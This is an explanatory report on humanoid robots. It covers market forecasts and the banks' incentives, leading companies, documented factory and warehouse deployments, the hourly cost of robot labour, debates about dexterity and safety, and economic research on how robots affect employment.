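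By May 4, 2026, three days after Meta bought ARI, Morgan Stanley's figure for 2050 was $7.5 trillion. CnTechPost gives the same billion robots and the same 302.3 million in China as the 2025 forecast. The increase must therefore come from more revenue per robot or a broader definition of the market. (Jonas has also forecast $25 trillion for 2050, but Maliarenko, in *$25 trillion in revenue*, makes clear that this covers the whole robotics sector, including self-driving taxis.)

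Other forecasts for 2035 differ by even more than the two banks' do. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts a little over 700,000 shipments that year, while the Bank of America Institute cites a forecast of 10 million. The consultancy Roland Berger forecasts $750 billion, 50 times Interact's $15 billion.

The forecasts are easier to compare as robots sold per year. If a humanoid lasts five years, as Goldman assumes in its 2024 report, a billion robots in use would mean 200 million sales a year. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) puts annual revenue at $4.7 trillion, rounded to $5 trillion in the title.

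| Forecast | Year | Robots sold that year | Revenue | Revenue per robot sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Isayama, January 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million | $38 billion | $27,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026, in 金融界 | 2035 | 6.48 million | $138 billion | $21,000 |
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | 2035 | 700,000 | $15 billion | $21,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 2050 | 200 million, if each lasts five years | $4.7 trillion | $23,500 |

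The forecasters expect nearly the same price and differ almost entirely in how many robots they expect customers to buy. Sales would have to grow about 26% a year for 15 years to get from Goldman's new figure for 2035 to Morgan Stanley's total for 2050, which is fast but not unheard of for a young industry.

Goldman is more optimistic than Morgan Stanley about the near future. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected 13 million humanoids to be in use by 2035. Goldman now forecasts sales of 890,000 in 2030 and 6.48 million in 2035. If sales grew steadily between those years, about 17 million robots would be in use by 2035. The well-known gap between the banks came mostly from comparing different years and an old forecast with a newer one. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty about whether customers will want the robots. Jonas warned on the podcast that there was "a lot of false precision" in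 such scenarios, and Goldman's record supports him, since its forecast for 2035 has grown 23-fold in about four years.

### Why the banks' interests matter

Investment banks earn fees when companies sell shares, merge or buy each other, and humanoid companies are doing all three. Unitree passed the Shanghai stock exchange's listing review on June 1, 2026, and two other Chinese robot makers, Deep Robotics and Leju, had filed for listings in May (卜, *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测*). A forecast of a huge market makes such shares easier to sell and gives the bank's clients a reason to trade them.

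On the first page of its 2024 report, Goldman warns that it does and seeks business with the companies it covers. Its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking. In the year before the report, Goldman had provided investment banking services to 62% of the companies whose shares it recommended buying, but to only 44% of those it recommended selling. Successful companies may attract both good ratings and more deals, so this difference doesn't prove that the fees influenced the ratings. Du also certified receiving no pay that depended on the specific views in the report.

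Morgan Stanley has similar incentives. Sheng Zhong, its head of research on Chinese industry, told podcast listeners that it was "not too early to invest" and mentioned the bank's list of a hundred companies involved in humanoids. But after a trip to Shenzhen in 2026, its analysts also warned that the industry could build too many factories, which suggests that the bank isn't only trying to sell shares. The conflict of interest is still a reason to check the banks' assumptions and to give weight to forecasters with less at stake. One of these, the market research firm Interact Analysis, has a much lower figure. It expects rapid growth to begin only in 2032 and says present demand comes from small trials, subsidies and partnerships.

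### Companies that build the whole robot

Tesla is making the most visible industrial commitment among the American companies. It develops its own humanoid, Optimus, with its own AI, and is converting its former Model S and Model X lines in Fremont, California, to produce it. An analyst from the bank JPMorgan toured the plant in August 2026 and briefed clients on the conversion's progress, according to 龙. Tesla can put the first robots to work in its own factories, so it doesn't need outside customers at the start. Goldman says carmakers in general could be early buyers of humanoids as well as manufacturers of them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has postponed public sales of Optimus to the end of 2027, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026).

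Figure AI and 1X also make complete robots but have no car business to support them. Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 in a deal that valued the whole company at $2.6 billion, according to The American Bazaar, and in September 2025 it announced a round that valued it at $39 billion. 1X concentrates on the home. It began taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, in late 2025 and planned its first deliveries to American customers for 2026, according to The Robot Report (2026). Two of its competitors, Sunday Robotics and Weave Robotics, chose mobile robots with two arms instead of a full humanoid body.

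Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids and compete largely on price and volume. Unitree is the best known, and AgiBot and the carmaker Xpeng also build complete robots. Chen (2026) reports in *China's robot rush* that Xpeng, Unitree and others are speeding up mass production. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 robots, worth about $2 billion. Unitree keeps roughly 60% of its sales revenue after paying the direct cost of making its robots, an unusually high share for a hardware company.

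But most of these sales have little to do with replacing paid workers. Half-size humanoids such as Unitree's G1 make up about 70% of expected Chinese shipments in 2026, and Morgan Stanley lists their main uses as entertainment, data collection, government projects and interactive commercial services. Customers that need physical work done may also prefer robots of other shapes. State Grid, China's main electricity network company, announced a 6.8 billion yuan (about $940 million) order for 5,000 four-legged robots, 3,000 two-armed robots and 500 humanoids. Citi's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) also expresses doubt that the human shape is ideal for many jobs, given the limits of batteries and robot hands. Investors in humanoids could therefore lose money even if the market for robot labor grows as they expect.

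### Companies that supply the intelligence

Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and Generalist AI develop models for robots and leave the hardware to other companies. They are betting that a model trained on many kinds of robot will do better than one trained on a single manufacturer's machines, and that hardware makers would rather buy such a model than develop their own. The American Bazaar reported in early 2025 that Physical Intelligence had raised $400 million from investors including Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and that Skild had received $500 million from the Japanese group SoftBank. Later rounds valued Physical Intelligence at $5.6 billion in November 2025 and Skild at about $14 billion in January 2026.

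The strategy needs no factory, but it leaves a company dependent on data from machines it doesn't own. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), robotics laboratories mostly scale up their own models on their own data, and their progress depends only weakly on the most advanced general AI models. If that changes, companies such as Google and Meta, which also develop general models, could gain an advantage over robotics specialists.

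Google's position is the closest to Meta's platform plan, because it already supplies models for other companies' robots. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is a partner of Apptronik, a Texas humanoid maker in which Google has also invested. Google therefore has an interest in robot hardware without having to manufacture it. OODA Loop's *What $5 billion humanoid robots taught me* reports that Apptronik raised $520 million at a valuation above $5 billion. The Innovator reports $935 million and a valuation of $5.5 billion. The $520 million and $935 million may count different parts of the same fundraising. The Innovator also names Mercedes-Benz and the tractor maker John Deere as backers, and both have factories where the robots could work.

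### Amazon as a customer

Amazon can profit from robot labor without selling robots. It has deployed more than a million at over 300 sites, mostly machines that carry shelves and sort packages rather than humanoids. Blue Jay, one of the newer ones, can pick, stow and consolidate 75% of the items in a warehouse, according to The Robot Report. Goldman estimates that automation could save Amazon about $72 billion in service costs by 2030. In the formula for robot revenue, Amazon gains the difference between the wage and the cost of the robot. Falling robot prices increase that gain, though they would disappoint an investor in Unitree.

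Amazon entered the humanoid business in March 2026 by buying Fauna Robotics, Pinto's earlier company. The purchase gives Amazon its own designers and some independence from suppliers. Its value to the warehouses is less obvious, because Fauna's small humanoids can't do much heavy lifting. Amazon also sells devices for the home, so the robots may be meant more for homes than for warehouses. News reports presented Amazon and Meta as rivals after the ARI deal. Both had bought humanoid startups, but Amazon has an enormous internal demand for physical work and Meta has almost none.

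### Whether these companies are in a race

Writers often describe a race to build humanoids, but the companies involved have different goals. Tesla wants to mass-produce a robot, Amazon wants cheaper deliveries, and Unitree is doing well by selling to laboratories and entertainers. Chowdhry's report on ARI describes a race that has accelerated over the past two years. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), published by the investment bank William Blair in May 2026, also names the prize in its title.

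Some of the rivals supply one another. Wang's group in San Diego did its research on a Unitree robot, and Meta built its prototype with Fourier. According to Morgan Stanley, nearly every robot developer still needs critical components from China and other parts of Asia. The American rule of July 2026 keeps new Chinese models out of the United States, but they can still compete elsewhere.

The companies' products vary, but they compete for the same scarce expertise and capital, so the case for calling it a race is stronger than that variety suggests. Few people know how to train a robot's hands, and Amazon and Meta each bought a company that Pinto had helped to found. By early May 2026, venture capital investment in humanoids had already passed the total for 2025, with about 46% going to China. Around June, Apptronik's funding round coincided with that of X Square Robot, a Shenzhen company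 valued at $2.8 billion, and with a stock market merger that the American manufacturer Agility Robotics expected to bring in over $620 million.

Being early could also matter because of data. Zhong argued on the podcast that wider use of humanoids would produce more data and so better models. These would attract more customers, whose robots would produce still more data. If the effect is strong, a company that starts two years late may never catch up, and the market for robot software could end up with two or three winners, as the market for phone operating systems did. "Race" is a fair description for Google, Meta and the model-only startups, which all want to supply the intelligence for other companies' robots. It also fits the competition for customers, since a warehouse that has hired one company's robots for the night shift doesn't need another's.

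It is uncertain how strong the data effect is. ARI's founders were betting that robots could learn from recordings of people, and if they are right, a latecomer could collect much of the data it needs without a fleet of robots. The word fits hardware makers less well for a different reason. Zhong compares China's support for humanoids with its earlier support for solar panels and electric cars. The support for solar helped make panels extremely cheap, and many of the manufacturers that had raced to expand lost money.

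## Can humanoid robots do paid work yet?

As of late 2026, probably a few thousand humanoid robots do productive work in factories, warehouses and shops, usually repeating a single task. Customers bought most of the others to entertain people, collect training data or do research. The makers of the working robots publish few of the figures a customer would want, such as speed, failures and how often a person has to help.

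### How many there are and who buys them

Research firms' estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 differ widely. Omdia counted more than 13,000 robots shipped (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and IDC counted about 18,000, worth $440 million in total (CGTN, 2026).

Shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 vary even more. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites IDC's count of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports more than 40,000 from China alone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives another Chinese estimate, of over 30,000. The two highest figures come from Chinese industry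 bodies, which have a reason to want the sector to look large. Different definitions probably explain some of the remaining variation. For example, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) includes humanoids on wheels, so counting only those with legs would give a lower total.

Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 and more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, as many as in all of 2025, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Its forecast of more than 50,000 for the year now looks cautious, since shipments could fall to about 12,000 in the fourth quarter and still reach it.

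Counterpoint Research also estimates what customers use the robots for. The table combines 2025 revenue shares from its *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) with shipment shares from a later release (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

| Use | Share of revenue, 2025 | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 26% | More than 60%, together with data and research |
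| Data production and research | 22% | Included above |
| Services and guidance | 15% | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 6% | 5% |

Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in the first half of 2026, some of them for trials. IDC's figures for 2025 are lower, with more than 85% of robots used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot company LinkerBot, put the number of humanoids actually working in the low thousands, out of about 20,000 installed in 2025. TechNode's source classes over 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, but "commercial" could easily include robots rented to dance in shopping malls.

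The mix of uses is changing. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). UBTech, a Chinese maker that sells mainly to car and electronics factories, also increased its share of global shipments from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter. It shipped about 1,000 robots in the first half and more than 3,000 in the next three months. If most of the third-quarter robots went to its usual customers, industrial use is growing faster than the earlier shares suggest. Humanoids are still rare compared with conventional robots. China made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

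### Figure 02 at a BMW plant

Figure AI has published the most detailed account of a humanoid at work. The company's 11-month trial of its Figure 02 model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, ended in 2025. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. They picked sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. They had to place each part within 5 millimeters of its proper position.

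Figure AI, which makes the robot, reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. That works out at three parts per car, so the robots loaded the fixture once for each car. With ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months' work for one robot at a time.

Figure set three targets and didn't publish the results for any of them. The whole cycle had to take 84 seconds, at least 99% of the loads in a shift had to be correct, and nobody should have to pause or reset the robot. The totals of 30,000 loads in 1,250 hours average one load every 150 seconds, which is about 56% of the required pace. This is a rough check on speed and could understate how fast the robots moved, since they may often have been waiting for the welding machines.

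The targets also show how demanding factory work is. At one load every 84 seconds, a ten-hour shift contains about 430 loads, so a robot that gets 99% of them right makes about four mistakes. A person has to step in each time unless the robot can correct the mistake itself. Figure writes that it learned from "every intervention logged", so people evidently did step in, but it doesn't give a number. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

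That model, Figure 03, has a harder task. It takes unsorted parts out of large bins and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* gives a reporter's eyewitness account of this work at Spartanburg, which is better evidence than a company video, though a single visit can't establish reliability. In June, BMW Group (2026) described the work as a demonstration and said development was continuing at the plant and at Figure. The plant's head of logistics called the earlier trial a success and said he was looking forward to deploying the new robot.

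### Digit in a Georgia warehouse

Agility, an Oregon company, has the longest commercial record. Its robot Digit works for the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where it lifts plastic boxes called totes from small mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO ran a first trial in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) cites GXO's total of more than 100,000 totes moved. This figure is more credible than most because it comes from the customer.

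But this is a modest amount of work. Even if Digit had moved all 100,000 in its first 250 working days, it would have averaged 400 a day. A person moving one every 15 seconds would move 400 in an hour and 40 minutes. The site may not have needed Digit to move more, so the total is a poor measure of its top speed.

Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. At $15 an hour, the price assumed earlier for a warehouse robot, that revenue would pay for about 11,600 hours of work, or eleven robots working ordinary full-time shifts for those six months. Agility's stock market filing lists three robots at its flagship customer, presumably GXO. The company reports 65,000 hours of operation in total, which may include testing as well as paid work.

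GXO evidently sees enough value to continue, since it is expanding its humanoid deployment to two more warehouses (Peachey, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, 2026). The new sites are in North Carolina and Tennessee and are due to start in early 2027 (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). GXO has also agreed to take up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Agility has commitments for nine facilities and a $300 million order for 1,000 robots. A party related to Agility placed that order, so it is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated buyer would be.

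Chinese factories use more humanoids than American ones, and their results aren't obviously better. Counterpoint reports that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots are on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. But MERICS quotes UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". This is probably the most useful speed figure available, because a manufacturer has no reason to understate its product's performance.

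### Human help behind the robot

A person can help a robot in ways that a video doesn't show. Someone may restart it after a failure, choose its next step when it gets stuck, or control every movement by teleoperation. Teleoperation costs much more than occasional help, because a teleoperator usually controls one robot at a time, while one attendant can look after many robots that rarely fail.

Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in October 2024, but people partly controlled them remotely. Tesla's factories are a more serious test, and Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing useful work there on any significant scale and was mainly learning. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, while Counterpoint's estimate that Tesla had nearly 5% of the market implies almost 800. Tesla was largely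 its own customer, so neither figure is evidence that outside buyers considered the robot worth paying for.

1X is more open about remote help with NEO, its $20,000 household robot. If the owner agrees, a company employee can control the robot for chores it hasn't learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby refrigerator and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Those times are more than a year old, and 1X has kept training its models. But NEO was much slower than a person even with a human controlling it, so part of the delay came from the hardware and the remote connection, a problem that better autonomy alone won't solve.

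Buyers may accept a robot that needs remote help. A family may be happy with clean dishes even if a remote operator guided the robot, though they may not want a stranger looking around their kitchen. Remote help matters more to an investor who expects robots to be cheaper than wages, because the operators have to be paid too.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of replacing one hour of a person's work is roughly

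*C* = (*P*/(*H* × *L*) + *m* + *s* × *W*) / *v*.

Here *P* is the robot's price, *H* the hours it works in a year and *L* its life in years. Maintenance costs *m* per hour, a supervisor who earns *W* an hour spends a share *s* of their time on the robot, and *v* is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

If a $20,000 robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, the machine costs $3.33 an hour. Adding $1 for maintenance and $5 for a quarter of the time of a supervisor who earns $20 an hour brings the total to $9.33. If the robot works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $18.67, which is 68 cents less than the median hourly wage of $19.35 for freight movers.

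Speed has the greatest effect because a faster robot spreads the same costs over more work. Doubling the speed would save $9.33 for each hour of human work replaced. Halving the supervision would save $5.00, halving the price $3.33, and halving the maintenance $1.00. Below about 48% of a person's speed, this robot would cost more than the wage.

Reported values can replace some of the assumptions. IDC's totals for 2025 imply an average price of about $24,400, and Figure's shifts at BMW would total 2,500 hours in a 50-week year. The estimate that a robot works at half a person's speed is close to what UBTech's founder reported.

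| Assumptions changed | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|
| None | $18.67 |
| Average price of $24,400 and 2,500 hours a year | $18.51 |
| The same, at 56% of the required pace, as at BMW | $16.52 |
| A full-time remote operator at $20 an hour | $48.67 |
| A price of $300,000, as in Agility's largest order | $112.00 |
| A person's speed | $9.33 |

The average price is too low for this purpose because it includes many half-size robots that entertain people and couldn't lift a loaded tote all day. Agility's order works out to $300,000 per robot, which may include several years of software and service. If that price also covered maintenance and supervision, the result would be $100 instead of $112. With the other costs unchanged, a $300,000 robot would have to run day and night for more than nine years to match the freight mover's wage. Speed has the largest effect when every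 assumption changes by the same proportion, but reported prices vary so much that price makes a bigger difference than speed between the cases in the table.

Nobody has published a working life for these machines either. Figure retired its second model after the BMW trial because it had a newer one. At $20,000 each, two robots that worked a total of 1,250 hours would cost $32 an hour before maintenance and supervision. It is normal to retire a prototype that early, but a commercial robot would have to last much longer. Rental contracts like the one between GXO and Apptronik can leave the risk of early replacement with the maker, which may be why they appeal to customers. IDC found that acceptance of such contracts had doubled in a year.

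Running a slow robot at night, as developers often suggest, helps less than it seems to. Tripling the hours to 6,000 a year reduces the cost only from $18.67 to $14.22, even if the robot still lasts three years, because maintenance and supervision continue for as long as it runs. Cheaper supervision would reduce the cost by about as much. An operator in a low-wage country who earned $5 an hour and controlled one robot full time would cost the same as a quarter of the $20 supervisor's time. The robot could then match the warehouse wage with no autonomy, if remote control allowed it to work at half speed.

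These estimates leave out the costs of electricity, installation and stopping a production line. They also leave out what an employee costs beyond the wage, and including that would favor the robot.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that today's humanoids will ever get good enough with their hands for the calculation to matter. His essay on the subject is dated September 26, 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*). Brooks discloses that he now works for a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. His argument still deserves attention because it identifies a specific gap in the training data.

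In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that before computers learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge numbers of examples, engineers had put the data into a form that kept the important information. Speech systems use signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems have a built-in structure that resembles part of an animal's visual system. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to store language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, although the earlier successes encouraged humanoid developers to think that robots could learn to use their hands from huge numbers of videos.

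Touch also involves much more than a single measurement of pressure. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, where a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could see as well as before.

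Figure and Tesla had both said they would train robots on video of people at work, which captures none of this. Brooks adds that many developers may be teaching robots the wrong thing. Their models go directly from sensor data to the next movement, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

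Readers raised good objections below Brooks's essay. One cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that factory and nursing work require a different level of dexterity. Another reader noted that skeptics had once said computers couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. This objection is stronger, because language models did succeed without the data that seemed essential. But the reader conceded that there is no internet-sized collection of recordings for hands. A third suggested that robots could use other sensors in place of human touch. Brooks did not dispute this, because he was criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone.

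The disagreement has narrowed since the essay. Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, so one of the two companies Brooks criticized no longer relies on vision from the head alone. The 3D-printed sensor from Pinto's laboratory suggests that the hardware can be cheap. Brooks praised an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches. This provides the kind of data that video lacks, but only while people are wearing the gloves.

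Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had proposed a set of everyday challenges for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, which Brooks considered telling. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could do several of these tasks, including washing a greasy pan and using a key, though they often failed. The robots had simple grippers and were trained separately for each task, so they are far from being general household workers. Still, the result makes the forecast of "more than ten years" look too pessimistic for minimal dexterity, though perhaps not for profit.

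The commercial deployments don't show whether Brooks is right about dexterity, because humanoids could earn money moving boxes even if he is entirely right. Totes and metal sheets are rigid and familiar, so a robot can handle them without much sense of touch, which is presumably why customers started with them. Figure 03's work with mixed parts is a better test, and a published failure rate from a few months of it would be more useful than another demonstration.

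Brooks also predicted that "humanoid" would come to include robots with wheels and simple grippers, and this is already happening. BMW is preparing its first European trial of humanoids in Leipzig, according to a company announcement by Torka. The robot, Hexagon's AEON, moves on wheels and accepts different grippers, Robotics & Automation News reported. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing types through 2030. If they succeed, enthusiasts could cite them as evidence that humanoids work, while Brooks could attribute their success to their less human design.

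### Falls and safety standards

Brooks's second objection, that large walking robots are dangerous when they fall, also applies much less to robots on wheels. People have springy legs and use little energy to stay upright. Most current humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to recover their balance. If the recovery fails, the legs can swing with the energy from those motors and hit whoever is nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size robot while it walks.

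Small humanoids make larger ones seem safer than they are, because the danger increases quickly with size. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks expects the energy its motors need to grow at least as much. The larger robot also falls twice as far, so it hits the floor with 16 times the energy. Meta's prototype Max weighs 48 kilograms and is 1.5 meters tall. If its center of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 350 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 3.6 meters. 1X reduced the danger with NEO, which weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering.

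Existing safety rules are poorly suited to walking robots. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe is to cut its power, which stops a fixed arm but makes a two-legged robot fall over. In 2025 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It covers factories and warehouses, so meeting it would not by itself show that a humanoid is safe around a toddler or an elderly person who leans on it for support.

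In the meantime, companies can keep people and robots apart. A commenter who evidently worked at Agility replied to Brooks that this arrangement, called a work cell, is normal for industrial robots. The commenter also described a plan to have a robot that could safely leave the cell within 24 months, or by about the fall of 2027. Agility is developing its next model, Digit 5, partly for safer work in shared spaces, but GXO's new sites will open with the current Digit 4.

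A work cell solves the safety problem but undermines the main argument for the human shape, which is that the workplace can stay as it is. If a warehouse has to clear people from an area before the robot can start, it could also redesign that area for a cheaper machine on wheels. Work cells also don't suit homes, because a family can't fence off its kitchen.

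## Whose jobs would working humanoid robots change?

Hardly any of the managers, engineers and data scientists Meta dismissed in May 2026 did work that a humanoid robot could take over. ARI's models were meant for physical work such as household chores.

Robots and AI software tend to suit different kinds of work. *How exposed is work to robotics* (October 2026) scores occupations on their exposure to robotics, or roughly how closely their work overlaps with what robots do. The average occupation scores 0, and each point is one standard deviation. The lowest-paid group of occupations averages +0.23 and the highest-paid −0.65. Scores differ more by schooling, from +0.85 for jobs that require the least to −1.22 for those that require the most.

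High-wage jobs are more exposed to AI, the opposite of the pattern for robots, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). The index builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that calculation is easy for computers, while movements and perceptions that any small child can manage are hard. Meta's highly paid office staff are very different from the typical worker exposed to robots.

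High exposure doesn't mean a job will be lost, because an employer still needs a robot that works and costs less than the wage. Exposure tends to fall as pay rises, but the correlation is only −0.42 (−1 would mean that exposure fell with every step up in pay), so robots are also a poor match for many low-paid jobs.

### Replacing, helping and filling vacancies

Economists call it substitution when a machine does a task that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, such as moving totes onto a conveyor, and complementarity when a machine makes a worker more productive. A powered lifting aid, for example, lets care workers move heavy residents without hurting their own backs. A machine can also do work that the employer has found nobody to do. For example, a nursing home with an unfilled night shift might install sensors that signal when a resident gets out of bed.

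The same machine can have more than one of these effects. If lifting a resident takes two people, a lifting aid helps one of them and may make the other unnecessary. The second person may lose the job or move to another task, or the position may already have been vacant, depending on the employer's budget and how many people want the work.

Household robots complicate this further, because people do most chores without pay. A robot that did a family's laundry might not eliminate any jobs, and it might free a parent to take paid work. But in homes that employ a cleaner, it would compete with that cleaner.

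### Industrial robots and local job losses

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that robots reduce employment. It examines American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work, and covers industrial robots, mostly machines that weld, paint, assemble or handle materials. It measures each zone's exposure to robots by combining the share of workers in each of 19 industries before robots spread with the later growth of robots in those industries. A town full of car workers therefore had much higher exposure than a town of farmers and teachers.

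American companies might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs directly, such as worsening relations with their workers. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the growth in robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. European purchases reflect improvements in the technology but not the troubles of a particular American industry.

Between 1990 and 2007, one additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and services, which had less business when factory workers had less to spend.

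The national effect was smaller because robots made goods cheaper for people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that employment fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42%. This estimate depends on a model of how regions trade, so it is less certain than the local one.

The local result held up under several checks. The most exposed zones had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990, and the car industry alone didn't account for the losses. Other kinds of machinery and information technology had no similar effect. But the finding may not hold for later years. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, cite a study by Chung and Lee that used the same method and found that the effect on local American employment became positive in more recent years.

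Acemoglu and Restrepo's model explains how either result is possible. Robots displace workers from certain tasks, which lowers the demand for labor. They also reduce the cost of production, and cheaper goods raise demand for the tasks that people still do. The second effect grows with the saving

*π* = 1 − *C*/*W*,

where *C* is the cost of having a robot do an hour of human work and *W* is the hourly wage.

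The $20,000 robot in the earlier cost example works at half a person's speed and saves only 3.5% of a freight mover's wage. At a person's speed, it would save 52%. Both versions displace people from the same tasks, but the slow one hardly makes anything cheaper and so creates little new work. A humanoid that is only just worth buying could therefore be worse for total employment than a much better one, at least until employers find many more tasks for the better one.

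### Growing companies and shrinking rivals

Companies that buy robots often hire more people afterward. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Companies that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their staff by more than half over the next 18 years, while those that never adopted them cut theirs by more than a fifth.

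That comparison exaggerates the robots' effect because the adopters were already larger and more productive. Koch and colleagues gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters and compared how the two groups changed over time. Within four years, robots raised a company's output by 20–25% and its employment by about 10%. The researchers found no job losses among the adopters' low-skilled workers. Labor costs as a share of production value fell by 5–7 percentage points.

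The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cited an early version of this research in *Spanish manufacturing firms increased their overall employment by 10 percent* (2019), which argued that automation is not a general threat to workers. That 10% increase can't support such a broad conclusion, because some of the adopters' growth came at other companies' expense. Koch and colleagues estimate that when companies with robots account for half of an industry's sales, those without robots lose 10% of their jobs. Companies without robots are also more likely to close.

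Most of the conflict between the Spanish and American results comes from which workers are counted. Suppose two furniture factories in different towns each have 100 employees. One buys robots, lowers its prices and grows to 110 employees, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. A study of companies that buy robots would correctly report a gain of ten jobs, and a study of the whole industry would correctly report a loss of ten. Acemoglu and Restrepo count everyone in an area, including people whose employers never bought a robot.

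The effects also differ by country. Koch and colleagues cite research on Germany that found no effect of robots on total employment from 1994 to 2014, but a large shift of jobs from manufacturing to business services. Such a shift can be hard on a 55-year-old welder even if total employment doesn't change.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Eggleston and colleagues studied nursing homes, a setting closer to the work that humanoid developers have in mind. In the 2017 survey they used, 26% of 857 Japanese nursing homes had some kind of robot. Monitoring systems were the most common, in 15% of the homes, followed by transfer aids that help staff lift residents, in 8%.

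Homes with robots had 3–8% more staff than homes without, after adjustments for size and other differences. But managers who can't find staff may be more likely to buy robots, which would make this comparison understate the robots' effect on staffing. The researchers therefore used differences between prefectures in government subsidies, which typically covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Some prefectures planned to subsidize many robots and others few or none, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the local labor market. On this comparison, robots increased total staff by about 26%, and managers were less likely to report trouble keeping workers.

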